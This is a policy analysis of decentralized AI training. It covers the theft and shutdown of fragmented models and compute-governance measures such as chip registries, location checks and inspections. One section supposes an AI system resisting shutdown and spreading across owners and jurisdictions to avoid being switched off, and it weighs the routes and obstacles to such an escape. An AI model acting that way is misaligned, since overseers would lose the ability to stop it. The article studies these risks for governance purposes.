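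The fragments saved the thief up to 40% of a training run, so rebuilding the model could take as little as 60%, short of Long's standard of 100%. Having to do 60% of a frontier training run would still stop a criminal gang, but not a state with a large campus of its own. A real thief might need even less, because the test mismatched all fifteen boundaries between the model's layers, while a network with seven stages has only six boundaries to repair. Nobody has tried the attack on a large model, and Pluralis ran all its tests on a single machine.

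A more basic limit of the scheme is that the transformations cancel out among pieces taken at the same moment. It defends against a thief who collects stages one by one, and the paper assumes that most participants are honest and that no attacker can hold every stage at once. A government that seized one machine from each stage at the same time would have a working model. In the Pluralis-8B run, a raid on Pluralis alone would have been enough, since the company held every stage itself.

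A developer with several sites of its own is in the same position. It could keep only a fragment of the model at each site, but it would want complete copies saved somewhere in case a site failed. The model's secrecy would then depend on where the developer kept those copies.

Fragments also change how hard a model is to stop. The table compares a campus with two ways of spreading a model out, using round numbers for the network of small machines:

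| Arrangement | To copy the model, a taker needs | To stop it, someone has to switch off |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | that campus | that campus |
| 23 sites, each with a full copy | any one site | all 23 |
| 7 stages on 15 machines each | one machine from every stage, at nearly the same moment if the weights keep changing | all 15 machines of any one stage |

If each machine holds a full copy of a model, the model is easy to steal but hard to switch off. Splitting it into fragments across machines reverses both. Storing each fragment on more machines makes the model harder to switch off, and Long considered this necessary anyway because participants leave. If each machine has a 30% chance of disappearing, a model split into seven stages, with one machine per stage, loses at least one stage 92% of the time. With four machines per stage, this happens about 5% of the time, but a thief can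 then steal each stage from any of four machines.

### Running a finished model

Training a large model takes a great deal of hardware, but a single server can be enough to run it. The trillion-weight model needs a terabyte of memory, plus some room for the text it is working on. A server with eight H100s has too little, at 640 gigabytes, but one with eight of the newer B200s has about 1,440 and rents for around $50 an hour.

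The same server would be hopeless for training the model. At 20 tokens per weight, and with every weight used for every token, training takes:

6 × 10¹² weights × 2 × 10¹³ tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Eight B200s working at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed would need about 700 years to train the model. Copying the finished model to them takes 27 minutes over a link of 5 gigabits per second, or a day and a half over a home connection of 60 megabits per second.

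A government that seizes a campus after training has ended may get the chips without stopping the model's use if anyone elsewhere has a copy. Such copies are already normal for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download.

Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing weights still does not spread the capability very widely, because running a model for many users takes specialized compute, most of which is in large clusters. The arithmetic supports this. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so the server with eight B200s could produce at most about 5,000 tokens a second for a trillion-weight model, which might serve a hundred people at once. Serving a million would take around 9,000 such servers and well over 100 megawatts, and a site of that size has an owner, an address and a grid connection. A single copy can still matter a great deal if its user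 wants to do one harmful thing rather than serve the public.

### If the AI system itself has reasons to spread

Some researchers worry that an AI system, and not only a person or a state, could seize compute to pursue its own goals and resist being switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that this could happen without any hostile intent in the design. He predicted that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because it can't win games while off, unless its builders took precautions. It would also try to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones, because staying in operation and having more resources help with nearly all of them.

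If the argument is right, such a system would have reason to prefer hardware that no single decision can shut down. That means spreading over more owners and jurisdictions, not just more sites under one company, which could switch them all off. Suppose each owner independently has an 80% chance of obeying a request to shut down within a day. The chance that all of them comply is about half with three owners and about 1% with twenty.

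Kryś and colleagues expect fully decentralized networks to make dangerous models harder to shut down, because the networks would have no obvious point of accountability or intervention. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the core risk of the kind of network Pluralis is building. A few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model on a decentralized network keeps running as long as enough machines remain to hold it, so stopping it requires everyone to withdraw within a short time. If the model earns money, participants lose income by leaving, and newcomers have a reason to replace them.

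Long describes one emergency measure in which large numbers of outsiders join a training run and submit bad updates. This works only if the network is poor at checking contributions. Covenant-72B's graders were meant to keep out such updates, and the better a network is protected from vandals, the less effective this measure becomes. It would do nothing against a finished model, whose weights no longer change.

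Long nevertheless concludes that such networks would reduce the overall danger from AI, because their training data and methods would be public and many people would share control. Public methods would help outsiders judge a model before it became dangerous, but would be much less useful for stopping it afterwards. The technique for making fragments worthless to thieves would make stopping it harder still. *Unextractable Protocol Models* acknowledges that the technique prevents outsiders from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. The paper proposes that a varied group of participants monitor the model together, which assumes that they would act even when doing so reduced their own income.

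No network has reached that point. Every multi-party run so far has had a coordinator that could have halted it, and the multi-site methods have one too. But halting the coordinator's machine may not be enough to stop the training. In the published algorithm for Decoupled DiLoCo, the syncer also supplies the step count that determines when the learners finish training. If someone switched off only the syncer, each learner would go on training its own copy until its operator stopped it. This would matter more if the learners belonged to strangers than if one company ran everything, because the company could stop the learners too.

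There are good reasons to doubt that a system could simply escape into dispersed hardware. Each machine has an owner who pays for its power and can switch it off. Running a hundred copies of the trillion-weight model on rented B200 servers would cost about $44 million a year, which someone would have to keep paying. Hardware also breaks. At the pessimistic rate in Google DeepMind's simulations, one failure per chip per year, an eight-chip server would need attention about every six or seven weeks. Even at a tenth of that rate, a system that depended on people for repairs could not last long without them.

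This dependence is a strong safeguard against a system that nobody wants to keep, but a weaker one against a profitable system, because the owners would willingly maintain it even if they didn't share its goals or know what they were.

Dispersal would also make the system less capable. A model split among machines on the internet runs slowly. Petals, a volunteer project, reached about 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. Full copies on separate servers avoid this slowdown, but they diverge if they keep learning separately, and Bostrom's argument implies that a system would also want to keep its goals from changing. To train a stronger successor, the system would again need something like a campus.

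A campus might be the safer place for an AI system trying to stay in operation. The owner of a site like Colossus 2 has spent over $35 billion and has strong reasons to guard it, repair it and keep the power on. If the owner found the system indispensable, it could be harder to switch off there than on a thousand rented servers whose owners had no stake in it. The general argument about self-preservation therefore implies that a system would try to keep running, but not that it would spread out to do so.

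## Is dispersed compute harder to govern?

Governments usually want to know who is training powerful models, set conditions for that training and enforce those conditions. They rarely want to destroy or seize AI compute. How much dispersal makes governance harder depends on whether a rule applies to a model, a cluster of machines or a single chip.

### Why regulators turned to compute

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains data or algorithms can copy them at almost no cost, but not chips, which are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute has four useful properties. It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of power. It is excludable, because suppliers can refuse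 to provide it. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and the operations they perform. Its supply is also concentrated, because a few companies dominate the key steps in making AI chips, so a government can act at a few factories instead of searching the world for finished products.

Dispersal leaves most of this intact. A thousand small sites need at least as many chips as one campus, and usually more, because training over slow links wastes some compute. The chips still come from the same few factories, and suppliers can still refuse to sell them. Measuring a run becomes harder only because someone has to add up the compute used at each site. Dispersal reduces detectability the most, but sites can still be detected until they become quite small.

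### Rules for models, clusters and chips

The best-known laws apply to models and their developers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must disclose safety information and report incidents (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*), and they face penalties of up to $1 million for violations. A company with a $35 billion campus could easily pay that, so the law probably relies more on publicity than on fines.

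Other rules apply to clusters. An American executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters with fast internal links. That is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty with a much stricter limit. Clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues, who like Rahman work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

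The newest export controls on chips also apply to how companies use them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered or have a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to close a loophole through which a company that may not import chips could rent them in a third country.

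Suppose an American company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 60 days. At 30% of peak 8-bit speed, it needs about 130,000 H100-equivalents, which it splits equally among five sites it has declared to the authorities. Each site performs 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, but the threshold applies to the whole model. The company therefore has the same duties as if it had used one campus.

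Cluster rules are less reliable in this case. Each site has 26,000 H100-equivalents, over 1,600 times the limit in the draft treaty, so all five would need monitoring. Under the American threshold, a single campus of 130,000 would have had to report, but five linked sites might not have if regulators had treated each as a separate cluster. Sastry and colleagues avoid this gap by defining a cluster as any compute that works as a single system, even if it is spread across several sites.

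A chip registry would list all 130,000 chips under the company's name, wherever they were located. If one site were in Malaysia, the November rule would probably exempt the company from the license requirement, though the exporter would have to report the shipment.

More owners or more countries would create problems that five declared sites under one company do not:

| The rule applies to | Five owners train one model together | One company uses sites in five countries |
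|---|---|---|
| The model | Works if the law makes someone responsible for the joint model | Works wherever the law covers the developer or the market where it offers the model |
| The cluster | Can miss the run if every owner is below the limit and nobody adds them up | Works only in countries that have adopted the rule |
| The chip | Lists the chips under five names, without showing that the owners are cooperating | Works if the supplier or the host country enforces it |

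### Which kind of dispersal causes which risk?

Kryś and colleagues list several ways in which spread-out training could weaken oversight. The first is proliferation, in which having more owners spreads advanced capabilities to more people. A company that adds a sixth site doesn't give anyone else its model unless someone steals it, but a network of strangers may train a model that no single participant could afford. Kryś and colleagues think this would matter most if companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. By their count, the leading startups had raised about $145 million in venture funding by mid-2025, and they aimed to match OpenAI's o3 model by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, which finished training in March 2026, was closer to the models of 2023.

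More owners and more jurisdictions also make a model harder to shut down, because more people have to agree to do it. Adding sites under one company has little effect on how hard the model is to shut down.

Kryś and colleagues also warn of compute structuring, a term that comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a large payment to avoid a reporting limit. In the AI equivalent, a developer rents from several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. A single developer can do this because the chips have several owners. If Amazon owned all the sites, it could add up the customer's use itself. With several cloud companies, someone has to combine their records, and national privacy laws could make that harder if the companies are in different countries. Checks on customers' identities would help, but in 2025 Kryś and colleagues found that work on them was progressing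 too slowly.

Dispersing compute makes it harder to detect only when it is spread across very many sites. If a company split a campus like Colossus 2 into a dozen sites, each would still be large enough to find easily, so big companies' multi-site training barely affects detection. Spreading compute across hundreds of server rooms would make it harder to find.

Moving compute to a country with weaker rules is a separate risk that comes directly from having more jurisdictions. So far it has affected policy more than the other risks. The American rule of November 2026 is a response to companies renting compute across borders, and it applies even if all of that compute is on one campus.

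### Countermeasures and their weak points

A developer that declares its sites is easier to regulate than one that wants to avoid the rules. In Rahman's simulation, distributed training could cross existing thresholds on clusters too small to require registration, at extra cost. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 participants, so its estimates of the resulting models' quality are much less certain than its finding about the thresholds.

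Rahman recommends several countermeasures and rates how well each would work:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

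These are one researcher's judgments, and some of the estimated burdens look too low. Rahman advises against limiting internet speeds, which would burden everyone, and against monitoring internet traffic, which would reveal very little.

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and every sale, transfer or disposal. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed starting the registry at the factories. Fewer than two dozen could make chips of the necessary quality at the time, so inspectors could count their total output and compare it with what owners reported. Dispersal helps a registry in one respect, because a dispersed run needs more chips than a campus for the same result, and hiding them would leave a larger gap in the records.

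But the registry would have to be very accurate. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 19,500 H100-equivalents, or one in 800 of those in the world at the end of 2025. Losing track of that many would not matter much if they were scattered among thousands of careless owners, but it would if one organization held them all. Registering only new chips would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which stays the same however many monitored ones are made. They want governments to find the existing chips too, using sales records, power consumption and intelligence work.

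A registry listing the address of every large group of chips would also be very useful to someone planning to attack or steal them. Sastry and colleagues count leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing compute. The registry could instead record only owners and approximate locations, with exact addresses kept in separate national databases. This would reduce the damage from a leak but slow international checks.

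**Location checks.** A registry entry is only a claim until someone checks where the chip is. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since a signal in fiber needs 10 microseconds to travel one kilometer and back:

greatest possible distance in km = reply time in milliseconds × 100

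A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km of fiber away, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the connection may be bad. The method is therefore good for confirming that a chip has stayed in a region, which is what enforcing export controls requires, but much less useful for finding out whether a thousand chips in one city are in one building or fifty. Rahman expects location checks to prevent covert distributed training if enough chips have them, but at this precision, finding the building would still require inspectors or ownership records.

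The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include it and two other export control measures in the annual defense bill. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The US chip industry association, which includes Nvidia, had described the tracking requirements as "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

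Negotiators were still working on the defense bill in mid-November. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose inspections instead of location signals. Laiba Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections and does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the quoted text supports the objection. That version also covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would do nothing about chips dispersed inside the United States, which has received most of the world's compute since 2022.

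*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that can communicate at full speed only within a fixed group and very slowly with anything outside it. A regulator could set the outside limit according to what the owner is permitted to do. To prevent dispersed training, the limit would have to be very tight, because DiLoCo and related methods need far less bandwidth than ordinary training. A tight limit might be acceptable for a chatbot, since a server that generates 5,000 tokens a second sends out only about 20 kilobytes of text each second. Services that handle video or frequently load new models would suffer much more.

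Another proposal would make chips stop working unless an authority regularly renews their license. This would give the authority strong control over dispersed compute, since a chip in a server room would need the same license as one on a campus. It would also introduce a common-cause failure, because an error, a cyberattack or a hostile government in control of the licensing authority could disable every site at once. The owner would therefore lose much of the protection that dispersal was meant to provide.

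Current chips lack these features, and manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable built-in software. Older chips would therefore remain outside such a system for as long as they were useful.

**Memory limits.** Most cluster thresholds count only processing speed, but memory is just as important in basic DiLoCo because every participant has to hold the whole model. Rahman therefore proposes also requiring registration for clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this limit would raise the hardware cost of an unregistered 10²⁵-FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra sites would require more purchases and staff, which would make the other countermeasures more effective too.

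A server with eight H100s falls below the limit, as Rahman says ordinary servers would, but one with eight of the newer B200s exceeds both this limit and the draft treaty's limit on processing speed. Every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register, along with many universities and companies that have bought a single modern server. A fixed limit will cover more of these buyers every year, but raising it would allow more powerful clusters to go unregistered.

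Progress in algorithms makes dispersed compute harder to govern. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same control over what people can train, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below a single H100 within three years. Regulators would then be monitoring individual machines, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible. For this reason, the treaty they propose would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is probably its most controversial provision.

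**Whistleblowers.** Dispersed sites need more people to install and maintain them, any of whom could report a violation. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting, a team of 50 would produce at least one report 39% of the time, and a team of 500 more than 99% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because a technician who replaces broken parts may not know what the machines are computing, and colleagues influence one another's decisions to report.

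The usual model for whistleblower rewards is the American financial regulator's program, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has recovered billions of dollars. Rahman reports that the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. A reward program needs no new hardware and could start immediately. It would work poorly against a foreign state, whose employees risk prison or worse if they talk and may have no safe way to collect the money.

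The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections of nuclear sites a year from 2011 to 2022. If AI inspections were similarly limited, dispersing compute would make inspectors less likely to visit any particular site but more likely to visit some part of a large operation. Suppose a country has 1,000 registered data centers and inspectors choose 18 at random. They would have a 1.8% chance of visiting an illegal training run that used one data center, and about a 60% chance of visiting at least one site if the run used 50.

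This works only if the sites are on the inspectors' list and the inspectors can tell what the chips have been doing. Training with *Decoupled DiLoCo* and similar methods also continues when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites simultaneously. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a country that uses small secret sites for forbidden research and monitored ones for large training runs. Inspectors could check the monitored runs for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of research elsewhere. But the owner might disguise the work, and a company with legitimate trade secrets would dislike such inspections.

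Investigators can also trace payments for hardware. The hardware for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on small clusters would cost billions of dollars by Rahman's estimate, and few private buyers could explain such a purchase. Banks already look for customers who split payments to avoid reporting limits, and regulators could look for the same pattern in chip orders. Tracing is much less effective at the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, because many companies could cover the cost from their normal budgets. A state can hide the purchases in its budget, or make the chips itself if it has the factories.

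These measures work best on private developers. A company needs suppliers, banks and staff, and all of them leave records or can talk. A state can control all three within its own borders, so other governments would depend on intelligence and agreed inspections.

### Is the problem urgent?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both worked on the Sastry paper, argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about distributed training are overstated. They say only around a dozen companies own data centers with enough compute for frontier models, even counting all their sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts. The article also relies on sites needing large, visible fiber connections, but this part of the argument has weakened since, because low-communication methods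 need much smaller ones. The point about ownership still holds, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

Chip rules take years to have an effect, which is a good reason to act early. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act at the end of 2026, its first requirement might not take effect until the end of 2027, more than two and a half years after the bill's introduction, and all the chips sold in the meantime could lack the required features. Heim and Pilz's point supports caution about monitoring small clusters, but it is a poor reason to delay adding cheap features to new chips. *Transformer* notes that more reinforcement learning would make training easier to spread out and possibly harder to monitor.

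Epoch AI is more worried about what regulation can cover in the long run. Enforcement that depends on large data centers cannot cover models that networks of small participants can train, and those models will get larger. For now, their training compute is far below the legal thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and half a percent of California's 10²⁶. If compute keeps growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, such networks would reach the EU threshold around early 2028, well before they could catch up with the frontier.

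Reaching that threshold would not necessarily put them beyond the law. An open network has to advertise for participants and publish its software, so regulators can find it without satellites. But regulators may have no one to hold responsible. A law can treat a coordinator such as Covenant AI as the developer, but after that team left, others restarted the network from the public code. Regulators would then have to pursue the new operators, the participants with the most hardware, or the companies that offer the finished model to the public. This is slower than dealing with a single company but far from hopeless, especially while participants need data center servers.

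It is harder to judge whether a model that lags behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Regulators have reason to worry about a network if it can produce a model that gives serious help with, say, making a biological weapon, not just because it has grown. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 10²⁴ in four years, only twice what Covenant-72B used. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging such models by how much risk they add beyond what is already available. If networks stay well behind and society has time to prepare defenses, governments may not need to intervene. That seems right, but only if the defenses are ready, which a training threshold does nothing to ensure.

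### Who should control the compute?

Some people want compute to be harder to govern, or at least harder for a few companies and governments to control. Kryś and colleagues present the case for this without fully endorsing it. If a handful of companies own the best AI, and people depend on it for work and information, those companies could gain enormous economic and political power. Models owned by many people would give everyone else an alternative. A network could also train on private data, such as medical or vehicle records, without the owners handing it over, and countries could cooperate on a model while keeping their data at home.

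Strict compute rules could make the concentration worse. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main risks and recommend leaving small-scale compute alone, reviewing the controls regularly and giving people legal safeguards. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the monitoring they propose, but argue that an unrestricted race is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

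Spreading training across more sites does not spread control among more owners. Kryś and colleagues expect multi-site training to strengthen the largest companies, because it lets them keep growing when no single location has enough electricity. Only more owners could provide a check, and two cases suggest that even they don't guarantee one. There was a dispute over who controlled Covenant-72B's network, and Pluralis had a large share of the hardware in its own run. Networks that reward participants for contributing hardware will also tend to favor whoever can buy the most.

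Another way to check power is to divide control over a campus while leaving the machines together. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, where a risky training run could start only if several parties approved it. Suppose five parties each have a 20% chance of approving a run they should reject. If a run needs three approvals and the parties decide independently, a bad run gets through about 6% of the time. If each party has a 90% chance of approving a good run, that run goes ahead about 99% of the time.

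This would be a better safeguard than giving every keyholder a fifth of the chips, since each could then train a smaller model without asking anyone. It would also preserve the speed and visibility of a single campus. But it works only while the keyholders are independent, and a government that controls the campus could replace them or force them to agree. People who distrust their own government therefore have a reason to want some compute under other owners in other countries, even if it trains weaker models.
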